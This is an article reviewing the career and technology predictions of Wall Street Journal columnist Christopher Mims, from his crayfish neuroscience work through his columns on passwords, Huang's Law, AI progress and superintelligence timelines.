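# Christopher Mims: from neuroscience and science journalism to the Wall Street Journal's Keywords column

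## From a crayfish laboratory to Quartz, 2001 to 2014

Christopher Mims is an American technology columnist at the Wall Street Journal. He joined the paper in 2014 and writes Keywords, a weekly column in which artificial intelligence has become a major subject. As a news-side columnist, he reports and argues under his own name for the newsroom rather than the opinion pages, so his column does not state the paper's editorial line. The Cato Institute's profile *Christopher Mims* places him in the Journal's technology bureau and lists subjects from bidets to brain implants.

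Mims came to journalism from biology. He earned a degree in neuroscience and behavioral biology from Emory University in Atlanta in 2001. He taught English in Japan for six months and worked as a laboratory technician at Georgia State University, where the biologist Donald Edwards studied the nervous system of crayfish.

### Scanning a live crayfish

Two crayfish that meet for the first time usually fight until one gives way, and the winner then stays dominant over the loser. Edwards and Jens Herberholz, a postdoctoral researcher, wanted to know what happens in the brain when an animal becomes dominant or subordinate. An electrode picks up one nerve cell or at best a few, so the two men could use electrodes only to trace a single pathway, such as the one behind the crayfish's tail flip. Herberholz told Olson (2003) that he wanted "entire patterns of brain activation", in *Hu uses crayfish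 to leap ahead in brain imaging*, an Emory report on the project.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the whole brain at once, but an ordinary scan of a crayfish turned out to be useless. MRI distinguishes tissues by the strength of the signal each gives off in a magnetic field, and the tissues inside a crayfish gave off such similar signals that the picture came out as one gray mass. The brain is also only 3 millimeters wide, and the team had no settings to copy because nobody had scanned the inside of a crayfish before.

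Herberholz remembered that other researchers had used manganese to highlight active brain areas in rats. Manganese changes the magnetic behavior of tissue that absorbs it, making the tissue look brighter in the right kind of MRI scan. Different tissues absorb different amounts, so boundaries that were invisible before can be seen. In a rat, the blood-brain barrier, which stops many substances in the blood from entering the brain, keeps most of the manganese out. Crayfish have no such barrier, as Zhang, Herberholz and colleagues, including Mims, noted in a 2004 conference abstract, *Observation of Neural Activity in Crayfish with Mn-Enhanced MRI*. One injection near the heart therefore reaches the whole brain quickly.

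Herberholz, Mims, Xiaodong Zhang, Xiaoping Hu and Edwards published the main paper the same year in the Journal of Experimental Biology. The team ran a long tube into the crayfish's circulatory system, scanned the animal, injected manganese chloride while it lay in the scanner, and scanned it again. They could not see the brain before the injection, but a few minutes afterwards it stood out brightly, as did other structures such as the foregut. Herberholz told Olson that identifying simple structures in a crayfish brain had previously taken weeks of histology (slicing and staining dead tissue). The scans took a few hours and left the animal alive.

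The team could image the brain's anatomy, but imaging its activity was harder. Manganese ions resemble calcium ions and enter nerve cells through channels that open when the cell fires, so busy parts of the brain should collect more of them. For the conference abstract, the team electrically stimulated the left or right antennule, one of the small antennae a crayfish smells with, and saw some brain areas brighten in a pattern consistent with the side stimulated. But their scanner settings work out to about 0.14 millimeters per pixel, or about 21 pixels across the entire brain. The team wrote only that the technique "has the potential" to pick out areas of activity, and Herberholz conceded that the resolution was not yet good enough to watch a crayfish's brain as the animal settled its rank.

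He hoped that stronger magnets would help, and they did to some extent. Herberholz, Mishra and colleagues (2011), in *Non-Invasive Imaging of Neuroanatomical Structures and Neural Activation with High-Resolution MRI*, used magnets two and three times as strong and got pixels about 0.03 millimeters wide. After shocking an antenna nerve on the left, they could see more manganese on the left side of the brain. Manganese stays in nerve tissue for up to two days, so a scan like this adds up activity over time and still cannot show a decision as it happens. Mims had no part in that study. On MIT Technology Review's author page, *Christopher Mims*, he later described himself as having been "a crayfish neuroscientist" in another life. That suggests a somewhat more senior role than "technician", though he was the second of five authors on the main paper.

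### ScienceBlogs

By the fall of 2005 Mims was working in New York media, at Seed Media Group, which published the science magazine Seed. In January 2006 the company launched ScienceBlogs, a network of independent science blogs. On the evening in 2011 when news broke that National Geographic would take over running the site, Mims told the story of its founding in more than sixty tweets over about an hour. Curtis Brainard compiled them for the Columbia Journalism Review.

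It started with a meeting between Mims, newly hired, and Adam Bly, Seed's founder. The company had money and wanted more visitors to the magazine's website. Mims had noticed many good science blogs scattered across the web, especially Pharyngula, by the biologist PZ Myers, and he wanted the bloggers to write on the magazine's own site next to its journalists. He believed journalism and blogging were the same thing in different formats, an idea he remembered as "quasi-radical" for its time. Bly wanted a wholly separate site and prevailed.

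Nobody had time to choose the blogs, so the intern listed candidates in a spreadsheet. The team invited the top 20 by estimated traffic, and the intern added a few obscure personal favorites. Mims did look at all of them. A surprising number of bloggers said no right away. Mims and one technical colleague then had to build the site. He did not know what DNS was (the system that connects a web address to a server), so he phoned a friend at MIT. The network opened with 14 blogs. Mims had forgotten the number by 2011, and Bora Zivkovic, who had once blogged there, reminded him.

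The bloggers had no editor. Mims reasoned that none of them would have joined without complete freedom, and that a new site had no institutional reputation to ruin. Because the staff could not tell anyone what to do, they tried to devise incentives for several people to write about the same subject. When the software had problems, the bloggers resolved them among themselves in a private chat channel. Mims left soon after the site reached about 30 bloggers.

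He concluded that you should ask for an equity stake if you are building a business, that things go on without you, and that talented bloggers would eventually get what they were worth because labor is a market. The last of these was already happening. By 2011, Discover magazine had drawn away Carl Zimmer, Chris Mooney and Ed Yong. He added that ScienceBlogs had launched his career although he never wrote for it.

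This account is Mims's own recollection from five years later, and it is humorous and incomplete. He left out the business details, which he called boring and had probably promised not to disclose, and he withheld the most outrageous stories about working at Seed for fear of reprisal. Arikia Millikan, who had also worked there, immediately disputed his joke that having no oversight meant no work for editors, answering that underpaid interns had coded the front page every day. The argument about reputation did not hold for long either. In 2010, well after Mims had left, Seed gave PepsiCo a nutrition blog on the network and had to cancel it after bloggers walked out. By then the network had a reputation to lose, and much of it belonged to people who were free to leave. The network shrank from over one hundred blogs in 2009 to sixty in 2011.

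Razib Khan, one of the original 14, also described the founding in Discover's *ScienceBlogsTM to National Geographic*. He wrote that Mims had contacted him out of the blue in the fall of 2005 about a "secret project". Khan had been blogging as a hobby for more than three and a half years and was skeptical. After some back and forth they agreed on terms, and he joined less for the money than for the chance to meet interesting people. He had always wondered why Seed asked him, since his politics put him on the fringe of the network, and had even asked Mims and other Seed staff. He finally found the answer in the tweets, and he thanked the "overworked intern".

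### Staff jobs and freelance bylines

Biographies of Mims tend to combine the magazines that employed him and those he sold work to in one long list, and it takes some effort to tell which were which.

After leaving ScienceBlogs, Mims was an editor at Scientific American for a time. By November 2010 he had left that job and was freelancing for magazines including Scientific American, according to ScienceWriters' speaker page *Christopher Mims*. He was also a producer at Small Mammal, where he helped the director John Pavlus make science videos for Slate, Popular Science and Nature, according to the Carnegie Council's profile *Christopher Mims*.

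His role at Grist, an environmental news site, is less clear. The Carnegie Council describes him as an editor there. MIT Technology Review says he blogged for Grist about "the converging crises of the 21st century", and Brainard called him a Grist blogger, "among other things", in 2011. "Blogger" seems the better description of most of his work there.

Mims was a contributing editor at MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the university, from 2011 to 2012, according to the magazine. Magazines usually give this title to outside writers who appear regularly, not to staff. The Journal evidently understood his role that way, since its 2014 announcement, which the Benton Institute carried as *Christopher Mims Named New WSJ Tech Columnist*, listed Technology Review among the publications he had freelanced for, along with Smithsonian.com, Wired, the Atlantic, Discover, Slate and Glamour.

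Quartz, a business news site and sister publication of the Atlantic, employed Mims first as its lead technology reporter and then as its technology and science editor. His subjects included Facebook's plan to find its next billion users and the history of the pumpkin spice latte.

### Stock-picking software, 3-D printers and a lost year

Mims was writing about AI well before it became a regular beat. In June 2010 he wrote a piece for Technology Review about the Arizona Financial Text system, or AZFinText, a program that traded shares based on the news. The Kurzweil Library's *AI That Picks Stocks Better Than the Pros* (2010), a summary under Mims's own headline, describes how it worked. The program took in financial news stories and minute-by-minute share prices. A machine learning algorithm used past data to learn how the words in a story, especially the names of people and companies, correlated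 with the price changes that followed. The program then bought, or bet against, every stock it expected to move by more than 1% in the next 20 minutes, and it never held one for longer.

Mims also reported which verbs moved the predictions most. The Reformed Broker's *The Most Stock-Moving Verbs* (2010), a post on a finance blog, quotes the list: "hereto", "comparable", "charge", "summit" and "green" lowered the predicted price, while "planted", "announcing", "front", "smaller" and "crude" raised it. Several of these are not ordinarily verbs, which suggests how little grammar the program needed. The effects were tiny. One "hereto" took $0.0029 off the predicted price, so a $30 share would need about a hundred of them to reach the 1% threshold. Details like these are a good way to explain a statistical system to a lay reader, because they show that the program relied on many faint correlations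 and not on understanding the news.

The Reformed Broker recommended the article but called the headline's claim about beating professionals silly. The research summary, *A discrete stock price prediction engine based on financial news* (2010), says the system beats the market average and "performs well against" existing quant funds, which trade by mathematical model. That is a respectable result, but a weaker claim than the headline's "better than the pros".

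His best-known argument at Technology Review, by contrast, was against the enthusiasm for 3-D printing. He published *Why 3-D Printing Will Go the Way of Virtual Reality* in January 2012, when a hobbyist could buy a MakerBot printer for $1,100 and the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay was promoting "physibles", files from which people could print objects. Mims called the enthusiasm a "species of magical thinking". He argued that people whose experience is all in computers work in a realm that engineers have deliberately sealed off from the mess of the physical world, and then expect the same limitless possibility from matter. He saw the same habit in mid-1990s talk of virtual reality and in Singularitarianism, the belief that accelerating technology, above all AI, will soon transform the world abruptly. He also argued that extruding, printing and sintering were not manufacturing, and contrasted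 the complexity of an iPhone with the simple objects that the printers produced.

Enthusiasts replied quickly. 3D Printing Reviews' *Will 3D Printing disappear?* (2012) asked who was claiming that printers would soon reproduce all the goods people rely on, and pointed to a printed jaw as the kind of success that mattered. Fabbaloo's *3D Printing To Disappear?* (2012) agreed that printers would remain limited for the next few years, but did not accept that the technology would go the way of virtual reality. Both replies have a point. Mims's reasoning works against the most extravagant claims about what printers will soon make, but his title predicts much more than that reasoning supports. To his credit, he put a note at the top of the piece sending readers to what he called an "excellent counterpoint" by the writer Tim Maly.

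Eighteen months later he was predicting a boom. His Quartz article *3D printing will explode in 2014*, which Boing Boing (2013) quoted on July 22, based the prediction on what had happened with an earlier technology. After the patents expired on fused deposition modeling, the method cheap hobby printers use, competitors rushed in and the price of a machine fell from $14,000 to $300. The key patents on laser sintering, which gives much finer results, would expire in February 2014, so Mims thought the same was likely to happen again. He still thought little of the hobby machines, whose products he called "basically novelties". But in 2012 he had listed sintering among the processes that were not manufacturing, and now he wrote, without mentioning his earlier view, that cheap sintering printers could let people make plastic parts as good as mass-produced ones.

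The evidence was thin for so firm a headline. Nearly all of it came from Duann Scott, a "design evangelist" at the printing company Shapeways. Shapeways had an obvious interest in more competition among suppliers, because it could not buy enough sintering machines from a manufacturer with a waiting list of 12 to 18 months. Mims's only example of a cheap sintering printer was a $3,300 desktop model from Formlabs, but Quartz added a correction explaining that the machine hardens liquid resin with light, which is a different technology.

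Mims returned to his skepticism in December 2013 with *2013 was a lost year for tech*, which called the year an embarrassment for the whole industry, without a single breakthrough product. He wrote that smartphones had become commodities, smart watches were the biggest letdown of the year, and Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was "a technology in search of an application". Companies, he said, had turned to acquisitions, tax avoidance and the evasion of regulations, and robot baristas might threaten service jobs now that rich countries had few factory jobs left to automate. He blamed the press for talking up bitcoin and Amazon's delivery drones, and he mocked companies for managing "big data" when their data was nowhere near big. He ended by criticizing his own trade, writing that pundits had made "countless dubious calls", as they did every year, and that nobody would hold them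 to account.

The essay annoyed people. John Gruber (2013), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called it "piss-on-everything cynicism", and Rands in Repose's *No Innovation in 2013?* (2013) suggested that Mims had not got what he wanted for Christmas. Om Malik objected more usefully in *Dear Quartz, maybe it's you that needs new glasses and a map*, arguing that such laments come from looking only at consumer gadgets and the web, which makes a year without a shiny new device look like a year without innovation. His criticism fits the essay fairly well. Mims covered Intel's chips and cloud computing only as business stories and did not mention machine learning, though he had explained AZFinText three years earlier.

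The Wall Street Journal's technology column also answered Mims. *Stop Pouting About Tech's Next Big Thing, It's Here*, published on December 31, 2013, acknowledged that Silicon Valley's hype makes it easy to get jaded. But it insisted that the year had not been lost, citing, among other things, "a new paradigm in machine-human cooperation". In 2014 the paper hired Mims as its technology columnist.

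## The first years of the Keywords column, 2014 to 2022

The Journal was short of technology columnists by early 2014. Walt Mossberg, who had written its Personal Technology column every Thursday since 1991, left at the end of 2013, when the paper's owner split with the team behind its AllThingsD website. Farhad Manjoo had joined from Slate in September 2013, but on January 17 Kirkland (2014) reported for the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, that Manjoo was leaving for the New York Times.

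Jonathan Krim, the Journal's technology editor, announced on April 23 that he had hired Mims, then 34. The announcement, which Roush (2014) reproduced in full in *WSJ names new tech columnist*, did not mention a predecessor. Krim wanted a weekly column for print and online readers, plus blog posts and videos. He praised Mims for "provocative and insightful" work. Within three months, Mims had drawn a strong reaction from many people online.

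### The password column

On July 14, 2014, Mims published *The Password Is Finally Dying. Here's Mine*, in which he gave readers the password to his own Twitter account, "christophermims". He argued for device-based authentication, in which people prove who they are with something they carry, usually a phone. Someone logging in to Gmail, for instance, would type in a random six-digit code that Google had texted them. A thief on another continent who had stolen the password would still need the phone to get the code.

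Many sites already offered these codes as a second step after the password, known as two-factor authentication. Mims thought the phone code was so much stronger than the password that sites could drop the password. Global News' *Is the password really dead?* quotes him calling passwords "a uniquely terrible kind of single-factor authentication". If the phone went missing, its owner could lock or erase it remotely. According to a reader's summary on the jobs site SelectLeaders, Mims also described Google's work on logging in with a phone or a "smart ring", and cited experts who considered the text-messaging system almost impossible to hack.

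Giving away the password was a good test of this idea because it left only the phone protecting the account, which was the arrangement Mims recommended. Strangers tried to log in hundreds of times in the first 24 hours, and none succeeded.

But publishing his password caused Mims other problems. Every login attempt made Twitter text him a code, and he soon complained in a tweet that he was getting about two a minute. Engadget's *WSJ writer gives Twitter password to the internet and the obvious happens* (2014) reproduced the tweet. He eventually moved the codes to Twitter's iPhone app. Worse, Twitter showed his phone number to people who had entered the password, and somebody posted it online. By the next day the number was out of service and Mims was switching his calls to Google Voice, according to Geeks are Sexy's *Journalist Publishes Own Twitter Password; Pays Price* (2014).

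In a follow-up column Mims called the exposure of his number "a glaring flaw" in Twitter's security. Programmers argued about it in a Hacker News thread, *What I Learned After I Published My Twitter Password* (2014). One defended Twitter on the grounds that people with several phones need to know which one to check, and that hardly anyone announces his password to the world. Others answered that Twitter could have shown only the last few digits, and that two-factor authentication exists for cases where someone else has your password, so the flaw also affected people whose passwords had been stolen. They seem clearly right, so the stunt did reveal a real problem.

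It also revealed a use for passwords that Mims had overlooked. If a site asks only for a phone code, anyone who knows your username can make your phone buzz all day. Even a mediocre password stops most of them from doing this.

The experiment exposed a login page to curious strangers for a day, which could not show much about determined attackers. Several people in the Hacker News thread pointed out that anyone who broke into your account with the mobile carrier could receive your texts, including the codes. This is still a problem. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, warns that an attacker who talks a carrier into moving your number gets your codes too. Chris Parsons, a security expert at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told Global News that a sufficiently motivated attacker can always get around any single measure, which is why he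 wanted to add layers rather than replace one.

Will Oremus wrote the most thorough reply, in Slate that August, which Low (2014) reposted in *Passwords Are Inconvenient, Insecure*. Oremus objected that Mims was just replacing one single authentication factor with another. He granted that people lose phones less often than passwords, but losing a phone would mean losing every login. Mims's remedy was also circular, because locking or wiping a missing phone requires logging in to something with a password.

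Oremus did not think fingerprints would solve the problem either. A sensor has to tolerate some variation in how you touch it, so it will sometimes reject the right person or admit the wrong one. You also cannot reset your fingerprint after somebody copies it. Separate passwords let people keep separate identities on different sites, too. He predicted that fingerprints and text messages would supplement passwords rather than replace them.

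That prediction has held up for twelve years, but the passkey, which is now slowly displacing passwords, is device-based, as Mims expected. A passkey consists of two matching cryptographic keys, a public one held by the website and a private one held by the user's device. To log in, the user unlocks the device with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan, and the device uses the private key to prove to the site that it belongs to the user. Muncaster (2026) explains in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that hackers who break into the site do not find the private key there. The passkey also works only with the genuine website, whereas a person can be tricked into typing a texted code into a fake one.

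The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group that promotes passkeys, estimated in May 2026 that 5 billion were in use. In its survey of 11,000 consumers in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but only 49% used passkeys regularly where they were available.

Passkeys look less impressive when measured by actual logins. Dashlane, which makes a password manager, reports that passkeys accounted for 28% of its users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay from July 2025 to June 2026. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than most, so I expect the general public's figures to be lower.

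Professionals are not far ahead. Pogorelec reports that the security companies Yubico and Okta asked 1,890 technology and security workers how they sign in at work. The most common answer, at 43%, was a username and password, although 87% knew about passkeys. Half had received a password when they started the job.

Mims was right about the direction of change but badly wrong about its timing. He was also wrong about the text message, the part of his argument on which he had risked his own account.

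### Cars, chat and chips

AI first appeared in Keywords in columns about other subjects. In late 2016, The Wall Street Journal's author page for Mims listed recent columns on the paperless office, Pokémon Go, electric cars, self-driving cars and what happened when he banned tablets at home on weekdays. In the self-driving column, he responded to companies suggesting that full autonomy was close by saying it would be a long time before people could get into a car and sleep or become absorbed in their phones. "A long time" is too vague to test as a prediction, but his skepticism about the companies' schedule was justified.

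Six years before ChatGPT, he wrote in another column that the technology giants were working on conversation-based systems that could profoundly change how people interact with computers. That column has held up better than his forecast, from about the same time, that the defining turf war of the next decade would be over office group chat. He also noticed that hardware makers were responding to slower improvement in chip performance by designing custom chips for specific tasks, an idea he returned to in 2020.

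The Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing, an association of business journalists, gave Mims a Best in Business award for his 2017 columns.

### Huang's Law

In September 2020 Mims argued that "Huang's Law" was the new Moore's Law. HotHardware's *Advancing AI And 'Huang's Law'* recounts that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of transistors engineers could fit on a chip was doubling every year, and that in 1975 he changed the period to two years. Moore's Law doesn't cover speed. Chips also got faster for decades, but from around 2006 those gains slowed even while the transistor count kept rising.

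Mims defined Huang's Law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, as the observation that the chips behind AI "more than double in performance every two years". The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes this passage and analyzes the claim.

His main figure implies a much faster rate. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told him that the performance of the company's chips on an important class of AI calculations had increased 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020. That is about 8.3 doublings in 7.5 years, or one about every 11 months. Doubling every two years would have produced only about a 13-fold increase over the same period.

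Tekla Perry used the name "Huang's Law" in an IEEE Spectrum headline in 2018, after Huang told an Nvidia conference that "there's a new law going on". Huang's example was the simulation of molecules, which Nvidia's chips had sped up 25 times in five years. Mims later wrote "I call it Huang's Law", and HotHardware credited him with coining the name. He applied the idea specifically to AI and used Dally's figure to quantify it.

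Joel Hruska replied in ExtremeTech that there was no such thing as Huang's Law. He argued that it could not exist independently of Moore's Law, that eight years of data were too few to declare a law, and that chipmakers had been making easy improvements that would eventually run out.

Dally's later figures help to sort these objections out. In a 2023 talk he put the improvement at 1,000-fold over about a decade for a single chip doing inference, which means running an AI model that has already been trained, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Reaffirms Huang's Law* (2023) reported. The Chip Letter gives his breakdown:

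| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats, which store each number in fewer bits | 16 |
| Complex instructions, which do more arithmetic in one step | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing, the part closest to Moore's Law | 2.5 |
| Sparsity, or skipping calculations that barely affect the result | 2 |

The factors multiply to 1,000. Without the manufacturing gains, the improvement would still have been 400-fold, so Hruska's claim that Huang's Law is only Moore's Law in disguise looks weak. His point about low-hanging fruit is much stronger, because a designer can go from 32-bit numbers to 16 bits and then to 8, but few bits are left to remove after that.

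The research group Epoch AI gets a far slower rate by holding the number format fixed. It found that the performance of machine learning hardware on 16-bit arithmetic grew 32% a year between 2008 and 2025, doubling every 2.5 years, which is slower than even the rate in Mims's cautious definition. AI models usually work well with less precise numbers, so Dally's figure is closer to what users of the chips gained. Epoch's figure is probably the better guide to what happens once designers have used up the gains from simpler formats.

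Mims quoted a warning from Steve Roddy, a vice president in the machine-learning group at the chip designer Arm, that Huang's Law could stop holding within a decade. Still, the evidence came largely from people with an interest in the story. Dally worked for Nvidia, which had just agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion, a deal that later fell through. Mims had also relied on an interested source when he predicted the 3-D printing boom. This prediction was better, because Nvidia's AI chips did turn out to be worth business readers' attention, whether or not their progress deserved to be called a law.

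In 2021 Mims argued in a column that artificial intelligence is not intelligent. This is compatible with Huang's Law, since faster chips do not by themselves make software understand anything. AZFinText, the stock-trading program he had explained in 2010, had made money in tests from faint correlations between words and prices. But the argument is little help in predicting what such software will be able to do. Whether a program counts as intelligent depends on the definition, and one that doesn't meet it may still write or program well enough to change somebody's job. A reader who took the column as a forecast would have been poorly prepared for ChatGPT, which was released the following year.

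### Arriving Today

HarperCollins published Mims's book *Arriving Today* in September 2021. In it, he follows a hypothetical USB device from a factory in Vietnam to a home in Connecticut to explain how online shopping has changed the way companies make and move goods. Because the device is imaginary, Mims can stop wherever he finds something worth explaining, but the reader never learns what happened to a real package.

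Much of the book is about the people along the route. Mims used the word "Bezosism", after Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, for the way Amazon runs its warehouses, with software that sets the pace of work and measures employees against it. In his account, automation removes some workers and also changes the jobs of those who remain, who have to keep up with the machines.

The timing of *Arriving Today* helped, because the pandemic had disrupted shipping around the world and Mims could cover its effects in the book. In January 2022 Dave Davies interviewed him for NPR about why such an efficient supply chain had broken down. The bookseller Porchlight gave the book its 2021 business book award for current events.

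## AI becomes a major subject of the column, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Until then, Mims had mostly covered AI in Keywords as part of other subjects, such as cars and chips. By 2024 and 2025, he was writing whole columns about how the models work, what they cost and whether anyone should fear them.

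Most of these columns were skeptical. Mims doubted that the models could reason, that companies' spending on them would pay off, and that they would soon become superintelligent, meaning able to outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work. These doubts are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not much evidence for another. For example, a company may still make money from a model that writes advertisements but cannot reason.

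### Losing steam

Mims gave his broadest warning about AI in May 2024, in *The AI Revolution Is Already Losing Steam*. Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024), a former IBM executive, quotes its central claim that "significant disappointment may be on the horizon", both in what AI could do and in what it would earn investors.

Mims gave four reasons. AI companies had already trained their models on most of the text available on the internet, so he expected further improvements to be smaller. The best models scored about the same on tests, and free ones from Meta and Mistral were catching up, which might turn AI into a commodity that nobody could charge much for. Running the models was expensive. People are also slow to change how they work, and although many had used AI on the job, far fewer relied on it or paid for it.

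Mims cited an estimate from the venture capital firm Sequoia that the industry spent $50 billion on Nvidia chips for training models in 2023 and brought in $3 billion of revenue. The comparison is a bit unfair, since companies use their chips for several years and the revenue is for only one. It also leaves out electricity and salaries, which would widen the gap. Mims called the gap alarming but thought the cost of running AI mattered more in the long term.

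The argument from test scores is weaker than it looks. Similar scores show that no company is far ahead, but not how fast all of them are improving. Scores also bunch together near the top when a test becomes too easy.

James Pethokoukis (2024) replied to Mims in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam or Just Heating Up?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He argued that it was probably too early to say the revolution was losing steam. He took Mims's points seriously, especially the one about the workplace, where Goldman Sachs had found that under 5% of American firms were using generative AI. But in the bank's survey of chief information officers, while only 12% planned to spend at least 5% of their technology budgets on it in the next year, half expected to do so within three years. Pethokoukis also cited Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which credited AI with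 helping to cut its sales and marketing spending by 11% in a quarter.

Nathaniel Whittemore, in *Is the AI Revolution Losing Steam?*, went through the column section by section on his podcast, agreeing with some parts and disagreeing with others. Wladawsky-Berger was more sympathetic and connected Mims's argument to the "productivity J-curve" of the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. On their account, a company that adopts a major new technology first has to redesign its processes and retrain its staff. Statistics largely omit this investment, so the benefits show up late. The theory makes sense, but it is hard to use to judge AI in the short run, because a technology that will raise productivity in ten years and one that never will can look the same in year two.

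Mims allowed that AI might transform all sorts of jobs in the long run. But he complained that investors were assuming it would get "so much better, so fast" and that people would adopt it just as quickly, and he wrote that "mounting evidence suggests that won't be the case". His prediction about the technology turned out very differently from his prediction about its users.

The same year, he published *What I Got Wrong in a Decade of Predicting the Future of Tech*. In 2013 he had complained that nobody would hold pundits to account for their dubious calls, and to his credit, after nearly 500 articles, he held himself to account. He said he had wrongly assumed "again and again" that an invention changes people's lives as soon as it exists. He also thought he had overrated disruption, the idea that a nimble startup can defeat a large company, because large companies copy or buy the startups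 that threaten them. He now saw bubbles as useful even when wasteful, and he no longer believed that technology drives all cultural change.

Several of these lessons suggest expecting less from the next new technology, which a columnist who has been too excited about new technology for ten years will naturally resolve to do. This served Mims well on the adoption of AI.

### The speed of improvement

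Mims's claim that improvement was slowing began to look doubtful within months. Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* pointed out that in about a year AI had gone from barely beating chance to surpassing experts on PhD-level science questions. The article also gave a good explanation for why so many people had missed this: hardly anyone does graduate-level science at work. Someone who used a chatbot to tidy up emails could reasonably have thought little had changed.

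The best later check is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most forecasters, predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

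The research group METR instead measures the length of tasks AI can complete at a given reliability, based on how long a human would need. Most forecasters expected AI to reach three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April.

Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Mims underestimated AI too, but he also wrote that the rate of improvement was falling, while Todd describes a trend that sped up after 2024.

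The shortage of text probably misled him. Todd lists four sources of progress, and training on more text is only one. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that score well. They let a model use more computation on a hard question before it answers, and they build software around it so it can use tools and work through a long task in steps. A company that has run short of web pages can still do the other three.

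Todd is not neutral, since he has long argued that AI is advancing quickly and was partly grading his own predictions. Still, he reported his misses, and benchmark scores leave little room for interpretation. A better objection is that mathematics and programming are unusually good subjects for training AI because a computer can check the answers, which is not true of much office work.

### Dumber than a cat

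In October 2024 Mims profiled Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then chief AI scientist at Meta and is often called one of the godfathers of AI. According to the column, quoted in Mind Matters' *AI is dumber than a cat?*, LeCun thought AI models were useful but far from rivaling the intelligence of a pet. He gave Mims two reasons for thinking people overrate them. People are used to treating anyone who speaks well as smart, but "you can manipulate language and not be smart". The models also have such enormous memories that they can seem to reason when they are only repeating what they absorbed in training.

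LeCun started from how language models work. A model uses the text so far to give every possible next word (or piece of a word) a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Josh Clark (2024), in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, called the models "dream machines" because this process produces something that looks like an answer. He therefore recommended using them to run interfaces and interpret requests instead of relying on them for facts.

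The description is accurate but leaves open whether a model can reason. A model can predict the next word of a nursery rhyme from memory alone, but to predict the last line of a calculation that appears nowhere in its training text, it has to do something equivalent to calculating. So testing LeCun's view means giving models problems they cannot have seen.

At the time such tests often supported him. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. A model that has learned the usual pattern of such problems may subtract the 5, since the numbers in them are normally needed for the answer.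 Several models did far worse when such details were added.

By the fall of 2026 the idea that models only repeat their training had become very hard to defend. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven the month before, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Nobody had written down the solutions for it to memorize.

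LeCun has a partial defense. He was talking about the models of 2024, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning and extra computation. He also never doubted that machines could become intelligent. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) reports on a lecture he gave at Columbia University the week after the column, about how machines could reach human-level intelligence. These points are less helpful to Mims's readers than to LeCun, since the readers presumably wanted to know what AI would be able to do next.

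LeCun was a better source than the ones Mims chose for the 3-D printing boom and Huang's Law. LeCun's employer, Meta, was releasing its own language models, so his doubts were, if anything, inconvenient for the company.

### Superintelligence

On June 13, 2025, Mims published *Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon*. He wrote that a growing group of researchers who build and study AI did not believe the talk of a takeover. His main evidence, quoted in Mind Matters' *Is tech hype starting to get deflated?*, was the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on logic puzzles. These models work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Beyond a certain level of difficulty, they suffered "complete accuracy collapse". Mims stressed that a precocious child could solve these puzzles with a little instruction, and that the models failed even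 when given the same kind of instruction. He also cited engineers at Salesforce, who found a significant gap between what language models could do and what businesses need.

The collapse could come from small errors adding up, since harder versions of a puzzle usually need more steps. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't repair a mistake, it will finish a 100-step puzzle about 90% of the time, a 1,000-step puzzle 37% of the time and a 5,000-step puzzle less than 1% of the time. Giving it the correct method would not help much, because its errors come from carrying the method out. A person doing thousands of steps in their head would also fail. A collapse on long puzzles is therefore poor evidence that the models weren't reasoning, though this calculation doesn't prove that they were.

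Even if the models of 2025 could not reason at all, that would not mean superintelligence was far away. How far away it is depends on how quickly researchers can fix the models' weaknesses, which a test of existing models does not measure.

Nobody had built a superintelligence by December 2026, so the headline hasn't been proven wrong. But "anytime soon" doesn't specify a date, and the pace of events since the column should worry anyone who found it reassuring. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of especially rapid takeoff.

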